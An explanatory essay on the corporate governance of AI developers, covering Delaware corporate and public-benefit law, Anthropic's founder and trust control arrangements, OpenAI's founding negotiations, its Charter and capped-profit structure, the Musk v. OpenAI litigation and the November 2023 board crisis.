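# Corporate governance of AI developers: commercial pressure, mission and the concentration of power

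## Who controls a company, and three ways AI could concentrate power

Corporate governance consists of the rules and habits that determine who runs a company, on whose behalf, and who can stop them. In most industries it interests investors and their lawyers. More people care about it at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, because several of them say they have a purpose other than profit but depend on very large sums from investors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, has a charter that commits it to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It had also raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to its stock market prospectus. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes that figure central to his reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

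People who invest on that scale usually want a say in how the company spends the money. How much say they get depends on the company's founding documents and the law of the state where it is registered. OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered in Delaware.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

A Delaware company's shareholders own it and elect its directors. The directors, as a board, manage the business or supervise the people who do. Executives run it from day to day. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the board in charge of management unless the charter, the founding document filed with the state, provides otherwise. The same statute also requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system cannot sit on the board, whatever work it does at lower levels of the company.

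Shareholders normally elect directors once a year. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the charter differs, and the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. If nobody runs against the board's candidates, each of them needs only one vote to win. But nearly 66% of the S&P 1500, an index of US listed companies, have tightened this rule by requiring some form of majority vote in uncontested elections, according to The Corporate Governance Advisor (2026).

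Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. But if the charter staggers the directors' terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders generally need cause. If one class of shares elects a particular director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Directors cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *removal of directors of a delaware corporation* describes this rule as well established, and Delaware's Court of Chancery restated it in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* in 2010.

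Executives have no such protection, because the board hires and fires them. Replacing a chief executive therefore takes a majority of the directors, and replacing the directors takes enough votes to elect new ones. These two powers are easy to confuse. For instance, a trust elects most of Anthropic's board but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

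Shareholders' voting power can differ from their share of the ownership, because a charter can create classes of shares with different rights. Fox Corporation, the broadcaster, has one class with one vote per share and another with almost no votes, according to an opinion of the Delaware Courts. Founders who want to sell most of a company and still control it often use supervoting stock, which carries more votes than its share of the ownership. Suppose a founder keeps 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 carries ten votes while the others carry one. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, with a tenth of the ownership. A charter can also let a class of shares elect directors while giving it almost no claim on the profits. Morley, a law professor, and Berger and Simmerman, two corporate lawyers, used such a class when they designed Anthropic's trust as the company's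 outside counsel, and they explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

Delaware law can treat a shareholder as controlling a company even without a majority of the votes. Since the governor signed the Delaware State Senate's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) on 25 March 2025, a person with at least a third of the voting power can count as a controlling stockholder if they also have managerial authority and the two together give them the power a majority stake would. When a company does business with its controller, any one of three safeguards is now enough to block a suit for breach of duty over most such deals: approval by a committee of directors with no stake in the deal, approval by shareholders with no stake in it, or proof that the terms were fair.

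*The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes the two fiduciary duties, loyalty and care, that directors owe the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and keep personal interest out of their decisions. It also forbids them to break the law for profit and requires them to make a real effort to monitor whether management complies with the law. The duty of care requires them to critically review the information material to a decision before making it, though they need not read everything.

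Courts enforce directors' duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not revisit a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if a majority of the board had no conflict of interest and the directors acted in good faith and with due care. The usual test for a breach is gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do, and even then a company's charter can free directors from paying damages. The argument for this leniency is that shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take too few. But if most of the board stands to gain personally from a deal, the directors may have to show that it was entirely fair.

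Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. No board could work without this rule, but it means that the directors of an AI developer can meet their legal duty while knowing little more about a model's dangers than the executives have told them.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

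An ordinary company's directors answer to the company and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not set weights or an order of priority for these interests.

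The balancing duty is hard to enforce. A director satisfies it with a decision that is informed, free of personal interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test that almost any reasoned choice passes. Directors owe the duty only to the company and its shareholders, and the statute expressly denies that they owe any duty to the outsiders who stand to benefit. A member of the public therefore cannot sue because the board struck the balance badly, although someone injured by a product may have a claim under other law.

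Shareholders can sue to enforce the balance if, alone or together, they hold at least 2% of the shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. In an unlisted company valued at $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion, a stake that only a few founders, funds and corporate partners would own. If the same company were listed, $2 million worth of stock, or 0.0004% of the company, would be enough. Listing therefore allows many more shareholders to sue, but courts still apply the same forgiving test, and an investor who sues may well want a larger return rather than a safer product.

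The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how far it has promoted its public benefit. It does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

The status is not permanent. Until 2020, leaving it took the votes of two-thirds of the shares. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) reports that conversions in either direction now require a majority of the outstanding shares. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) notes that the same reform ended the statutory appraisal right, which let dissenting shareholders have a court value their shares. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board has to propose the change before shareholders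 can vote. A charter may require a larger majority, and then only a vote of that size can lower the requirement. Without such a clause, a person with 50.1% of the votes can end the public benefit purpose without other shareholders' support, provided the board is willing to propose it.

PBC status therefore mostly permits directors to hold back a product for the public's sake, and they have nearly as much legal cover if they ship it. Investors take that permission seriously. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some of them to discount Anthropic's stock, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit, that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

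### Charities and the attorney general

A nonprofit has no shareholders with a claim on its profits, and its purpose comes first. It receives tax exemption and other advantages in return for keeping to that purpose, which the state attorney general can enforce. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, likens this arrangement to a contract between the organisation and the state. For OpenAI, the states are California and Delaware, whose courts may look beyond the founding documents to other evidence of what the organisation promised, such as blog posts and interviews.

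On paper, this is a stronger commitment than a PBC makes, because the mission outranks profit and the attorney general, who is outside the organisation, can enforce it. Many nonprofit boards choose their own successors, and under Delaware law a nonprofit's governing body can generally amend the charter by majority vote unless the charter requires members' approval. If a nonprofit has no voting members, the attorney general is the main check on its board. Frazier doubts that attorneys general as a group have the resources or political will for the job, though this leaves open how a particular one would act in a case as prominent as OpenAI's. He proposes that Congress charter frontier developers and supervise their structure directly.

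A charity can also own or control a for-profit company and appoint its directors. The charity's duty to its mission governs how it chooses them, but does not by itself change the duties they owe as directors.

### Three kinds of concentration

Fears that AI will concentrate power run together several different outcomes, and a board can make one less likely while it brings another closer.

**Market concentration** means that one or a few companies hold power over customers, rivals and governments. The supply of computing is an example. Anthropic has committed to about $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. It must pay $111 billion of this to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. These three companies receive more than half of the total, and Google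 competes with Anthropic in selling AI models.

**Personal control** is power over a company held by one person or a few people. A company can be under personal control without dominating any market. The rocket company SpaceX's 2026 public listing concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

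**Transfer of control to AI** occurs when decisions pass from people to AI systems that people cannot reliably check or reverse. It is most likely to begin in AI research. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", so that AI systems improve their own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Automating research transfers control only if staff keep approving the systems' work after they can no longer judge it.

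Measures against one of these problems can worsen another. For example, a company can shield its founders from investors' pressure to grow. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's seven founders will jointly direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The company justifies this by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement may well protect safety work from impatient shareholders, but it also concentrates personal control, because shareholders can no longer overrule the founders even when the founders are wrong. Seven people are harder to capture than a single dominant founder, but the arrangement still depends on the judgment of a small group who have worked together for years.

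Slowing down has a similar drawback, because a developer that pauses out of caution may lose the lead to a less careful rival. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's position is that it will not slow development unless the industry does so together. More competitors mean less market concentration, but they also leave each company less time, which gives it good reason to let AI systems work without the checks its staff would otherwise make.

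### One decision, worked through

Imagine a listed PBC with a finished model that should bring in $1 billion a month. Its safety team asks the board to hold the model back for three months for more testing. A rival is six weeks behind.

If the company releases now, it leads by six weeks. If it waits and the rival does not, the rival's model comes out in week six, seven weeks before the company's. The delay also postpones about $3 billion of sales. The first six weeks of testing only use up the company's lead, so the dispute is over the other seven weeks and whether anyone can persuade the rival to wait as well.

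The delay's effect on market concentration depends on which company is already dominant. If the rival is the largest seller, having a better product than anyone else for seven weeks may win it customers on long contracts, which would make it more dominant. If the company that delays is the dominant one, the delay reduces its dominance.

Whether a board's decision to delay a model's release will last depends on whether one person controls the company. If shareholders are dispersed and directors don't serve staggered terms, angry investors could gather a majority and replace the board, though the thirteen-week delay may be over before they succeed. A founder who holds most of the votes can either protect the delay from every other investor or appoint new directors who will release the model.

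Delaying sales may do nothing to reduce the risk of a transfer of control to AI. During the three months, the company can keep using the model internally to write the code and run the experiments for the next one. The company would then look cautious to the public while the work that most needs checking sped up. If the model had also run most of its own safety tests, the directors would be relying on a report that the executives who signed it could not fully verify. To address this risk, the board would have to restrict internal use too, which would cost the company more and be hard for outsiders to confirm.

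The law would accept either vote. Directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake would be safe in court whether they waited or released, and owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict under the PBC statute. The outcome therefore depends on facts about power and information that differ from one developer to the next, and four questions bring them out:

1. **Who appoints the directors?** The answer may be the shareholders at large, a founder with supervoting stock, a charity, a trust, or the board itself.
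2. **Who can override them?** Shareholders may be able to remove directors or rewrite the charter, and an attorney general may be able to intervene. Even a body set up to be independent can have someone above it: the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust, as Morley and his co-authors describe it, let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.
3. **What do the directors know?** A right to information often has limits. Under that same design the trustees could request whatever their purpose reasonably required, but the company could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information.
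4. **What happens when they act?** A vote that is valid in law can still fail if the staff threaten to leave, if investors withhold money, or if a partner that supplies the computing takes the other side.

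## OpenAI's founding: a nonprofit meant to keep AGI out of one person's hands

OpenAI's founders did not want Google to be the first to build AGI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did. If so, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

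Google already owned DeepMind, the laboratory Demis Hassabis co-founded. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email is evidence of Musk's fears but doesn't establish what Hassabis planned.

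The founders first planned to put the technology in a charity. In June 2015 Altman suggested that a foundation own it and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that required when it was unclear: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. By November he planned a Delaware nonprofit with himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever as directors. The three would elect two outsiders by majority vote. He also wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published this plan, with many of the emails that follow, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

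Under the November plan, the board would choose its own members, and no shareholder could remove them. This would have kept AGI out of investors' control, but it relied on a handful of directors to keep each other in check. Musk doubted this structure from the start and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

### The 2017 negotiations

Within two years, the nonprofit needed far more computing than its donors could pay for. By OpenAI's count, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). In July 2017, Sutskever asked to expand from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. The chips would cost $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, an upper limit about seventy times the donations.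 He also estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs.

Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed running OpenAI as a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and as a for-profit company from 2018, then turning it into a government project at an unspecified later date. On 11 August 2017, an OpenAI system beat leading human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for the next step. The four men then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

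Musk wanted most of the equity. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between him and OpenAI, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. According to OpenAI, the only source for this remark, Musk said on one call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Musk proposed a board structure in an email of 13 September. Investors in the first round would appoint four directors, and Musk would hold a large majority of that round. Holders of common stock would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to twelve people, or probably sixteen if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter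 of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else on such a board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

Musk's control might not have faded. Under the terms in the same email, adding or removing a director would take the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a newcomer. With four of the first seven seats, Musk could have stopped the board from growing past the point where he controlled it. The large equity stake gave him another way to keep control. Brockman and Zilis discussed in their messages when the fixed seats would give way to a traditional board. After that change, a majority of the shares would have let him elect every director.

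On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., to house the new business. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they still wanted to work with Musk, and would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire to do so, but that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control. They no longer thought his intention was enough, because in the talks he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying he hated the job.

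Musk had answered this worry by saying that the others could always leave. Sutskever and Brockman rejected this answer because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any person in it, so a resignation would no longer hurt it. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in building "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to" when they could design one that prevented this. Their objection would apply to anyone in Musk's position, however good their character.

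They were also uneasy about Altman, because they could not work out what he wanted. He had given changing explanations of why he needed the title of chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats these questions as an early sign of the conflicts that followed. In the same email, they credited Altman with holding firm on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to avoid the question. They blamed themselves for that, and admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years guide their decisions.

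Sutskever and Brockman thought the nonprofit had worked because Musk and Altman were both involved and Altman acted as a counterweight to Musk. They said they were much worse at playing that role themselves. OpenAI had no rule that would provide a new counterweight if either Musk or Altman left.

"Discussions are over", Musk replied nine minutes later. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, with a budget that would start at a billion dollars and grow, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he resigned as co-chair.

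OpenAI selected and redacted these emails and wrote the commentary while Musk was suing it. Its headings are harsher than his words. OpenAI says he demanded "absolute control", but his own email describes control that would shrink. Still, the main evidence is the emails themselves, which the participants wrote years before any lawsuit. By late summer 2017, both sides wanted a for-profit company, but they disagreed over who would run it.

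### The Charter and who could enforce it

In his January 2018 reply to Musk, Brockman said he wanted OpenAI to keep "the moral high ground", try to remain a nonprofit, owe a fiduciary duty to humanity and refuse a "down-to-the-wire race". Later that year OpenAI published these ideas in its Charter, a page of principles that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

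The Charter commits OpenAI to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It has no test for "unduly", and in practice the nonprofit's directors decide what the clause means. A rival or customer who thought OpenAI had become too dominant could cite the clause in public, but it would not give them a right to sue. A state attorney general could still invoke it as evidence of what the charity had promised.

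The next clause reads "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Humanity as a whole cannot sue, so the only enforceable duty is the narrower one that every charity's directors owe to its stated purpose. The wording may still have had some effect inside the company, because a director or employee who objected to a profitable plan could cite it.

The third commitment is the most unusual for a company. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details left to case-by-case agreements.

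OpenAI itself judges whether the rival shares its values, whether it is careful enough and how close it is to AGI. It is easy to misjudge each of these in one's own favour, particularly after years of trying to win. The rival cannot demand OpenAI's help under the clause, and may not want or trust that help. The nonprofit's board could order the company to stop, but an outsider trying to force it to do so would have to prove in court that the odds of AGI within two years had passed 50%, and experts' estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades.

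Honouring the commitment would give both laboratories more time for safety work, but it would also leave the leading project with one fewer competitor and with help from OpenAI's staff. For founders who had feared a single winner, this could make sense only if that project's governance kept any one person from controlling the AGI it built. The Charter requires the project to be value-aligned and safety-conscious, but sets no other conditions on how it is run.

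OpenAI has since changed its emphasis. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and wants democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, to settle the key decisions. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before it goes further. The new text has no clause on stepping aside for a rival, but the Charter, which does, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, therefore goes a little too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Still, working with other projects for a period is a much weaker commitment than ceasing to compete, and there is no statement of which text prevails.

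### How the capped profit worked

OpenAI still needed money for computing after it published its Charter. In December 2018 Musk wrote to his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The following March, OpenAI (2019) announced in *OpenAI LP* that the nonprofit had set up a limited partnership to raise money. In this kind of business, investors put in money and a general partner runs things. The nonprofit kept control of the partnership, and most of the staff moved to it.

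Each investor agreed with OpenAI, before paying in, on a multiple of the investment at which the return would stop. For the first round the multiple was 100. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and everything above that went to the nonprofit:

| Value of the $10 million stake without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing |
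| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

OpenAI designed the 100x cap on investors' returns to matter only if the company became one of the most successful investments in history. It thought that AGI could create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors, and wanted the public to have the surplus. In its later post on planning for AGI, OpenAI gave a second reason, which was that the cap would leave shareholders with less to gain from releasing a dangerous system.

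Later investors accepted lower caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round and so was not subject to that round's cap of 100 times the investment. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post that collects what is known about the terms, Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". With a cap of 8 times, the investor in the table's first row would keep $80 million of the $400 million and the nonprofit would get $320 million. The post also cites press reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, so it would hardly limit an investor who waited long enough. OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in 2025.

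A cap limits how much money a person can take out of a company, but doesn't affect who makes its decisions. If Musk had accepted a cap in 2017 that let him earn only the $80 billion for his Mars city, he would still have appointed four of the seven directors and served as chief executive, and could have decided when to release AGI and to whom. Sutskever and Brockman's complaint would still have applied. Even someone with no shares can hold that kind of power if the board won't or can't remove them.

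Separate rules covered control of the partnership. The nonprofit's board governed it, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those directors could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. Investors and employees signed papers, with the warning in a large purple box, accepting that the duty to the Charter came first even if they lost some or all of their stake. The signatures mostly protected OpenAI by making it hard for an investor to sue the company for putting safety before profit, and they gave the public no way to sue if it put profit first.

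In March 2019, three of OpenAI's eight directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were employees. One of the other five was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. The board could formally refuse any investor, but it had to keep finding billions of dollars for computing, which gave a large partner influence even without a vote. Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling whatever OpenAI developed short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. The contract may have allowed a refusal, but refusing would have put at risk the income meant to fund the research.

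### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, alleging that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had taken what donors gave for a public purpose and used it for private gain. He also claimed unjust enrichment, but dropped his fraud claims just before the trial began (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). Microsoft stood trial only for aiding and abetting the alleged breach of trust, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing.

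Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the 2025 restructuring. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that he sought up to $134 billion, while The Free Press Journal reports $150 billion. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

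OpenAI's defence drew heavily on the 2017 emails. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) summarises the company's argument that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have unilateral control. The company's lawyers also argued that his donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

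The emails undercut Musk's claim that the others deceived him as a donor. They are a much weaker answer to the charitable-trust claim. If OpenAI's managers misused a charity's assets, it would not matter that Musk had once hoped to do something similar, because the assets were dedicated to the charity's purpose and he had no right to sign them away. The emails mattered more to the question of timing, because Musk had discussed a for-profit company in 2017. OpenAI says that it sent him the announcement of the capped-profit partnership in advance, and that he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in it.

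A claim for breach of charitable trust must be filed within three years of when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the harm, and a claim for unjust enrichment within two. Musk's claims were therefore too late if he knew or should have known before August 2021 for the first and August 2022 for the second. He testified that he grasped the full extent of the change only in 2023. He told the court that suspecting somebody might steal your car is different from the theft, and SFist reports that he said he would have sued earlier if he had believed earlier that the charity was gone.

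On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The verdict form instructed jurors to stop once they found a claim out of time, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped. No court has decided the charitable-trust claim on its merits, as Fortune (2026) noted on the day of the verdict. Musk overstated the ruling when he called it a licence to loot charities, since it established only that one donor had sued too late.

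Musk immediately announced that he would appeal. Other claims in the lawsuit are still open, and a party normally can't appeal until the whole case ends, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case written after 10 August 2026, reports that the judge had not entered one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit in the summer is in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets.

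The open claims concern market concentration. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors, in part by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing rivals and by making exclusive deals on technology and computing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has voiced doubts, citing "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing the claims. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate. She ordered both sides to send people with full authority to settle, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. A settlement could leave the question about the charity permanently unanswered.

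The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that private individuals are poor enforcers of a nonprofit's mission, and the case supports this. Few donors could afford such a suit, and Musk, who could, was running a competitor. OpenAI had also changed in stages over eight years, so a donor who sued at the first stage might have had no harm to show, while one who waited for proof risked missing the filing deadline. In a motion before the trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing to bring the charitable-trust claim at all, but the judge let the claim go to trial. Had she agreed, even a prompt lawsuit by OpenAI's largest early donor would have failed, and enforcement would have fallen to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

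## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and loses

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The following Tuesday they agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats, although no court, shareholder or attorney general had overruled them.

The board had six members that week. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the outsiders held equity in OpenAI. The directors chose and removed one another. Dismissing the chief executive took four votes, so the outsiders needed one of the employees to vote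 with them.

Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. He had questioned Altman's motives as early as the 2017 negotiations, and by November 2023 he had been thinking about replacing him for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, taken under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, he said that replacing Altman became feasible only when several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". When he testified, Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some reason to be lenient toward it.

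### From Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for the dismissal in its announcement, which was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. It gave no example. OpenAI named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition". The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president and report to Murati. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. Three more people had left by that evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

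OpenAI's executives then met the board and said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

Over the weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both companies. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He was on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders. He "really did not want" the merger, but the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Combining two of the leading developers would have removed Altman's personal control but increased market concentration.

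On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, including Murati and Sutskever. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes Sutskever's public statement that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions".

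The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back at once. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a software executive, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Altman wrote in a message to staff, which OpenAI published, that "we didn't lose a single employee".

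### What the directors said about candour and safety

The directors' own explanation for the dismissal is narrower than the popular account, in which directors worried about safety tried to stop an executive who was moving too fast. Toner testified by video at the 2026 trial that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her testimony alongside his reply. McCauley also named resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior managers had brought to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to Piedmont Exedra.

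Toner had given more detail on a podcast in 2024. She said that executives had shown the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations", as quoted in TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati*. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

Much of the written case against Altman came from Sutskever. After he raised his concerns with the three outsiders, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other, and a second memo about Brockman. He sent the first only to the outsiders, in a disappearing email. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them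 disappear."

One episode in the memo did involve safety. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed models before release. The memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the need for such a review of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched that November. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and had not asked Kwon. Two years later he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. TechYes reports that Murati testified she had made sure the model was reviewed. The accusation was that Altman had misdescribed a safety procedure, and there is no evidence here that OpenAI released a dangerous model.

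Still, candour and safety were hard to separate on this board. McCauley said the nonprofit structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. She and Toner did not work at OpenAI, and Sutskever remembered seeing McCauley there about as often as the board met. If they could not believe the chief executive about small matters, they had little way of knowing whether to believe him about a dangerous model. McCauley expected "the stakes" for AI safety to get much higher. Sutskever made a similar connection at the trial, calling Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

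Altman denies the accusations. When Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them, he said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

The way Sutskever gathered his evidence gives Altman a better defence than that denial does. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Another executive had made a claim to her about why Altman left Y Combinator, and Sutskever did not check it with that executive. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but he knew of no attempt to interview them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

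Murati has since said in sworn video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her first-hand account makes the general complaint more credible, but it doesn't confirm the stories she had passed on from others.

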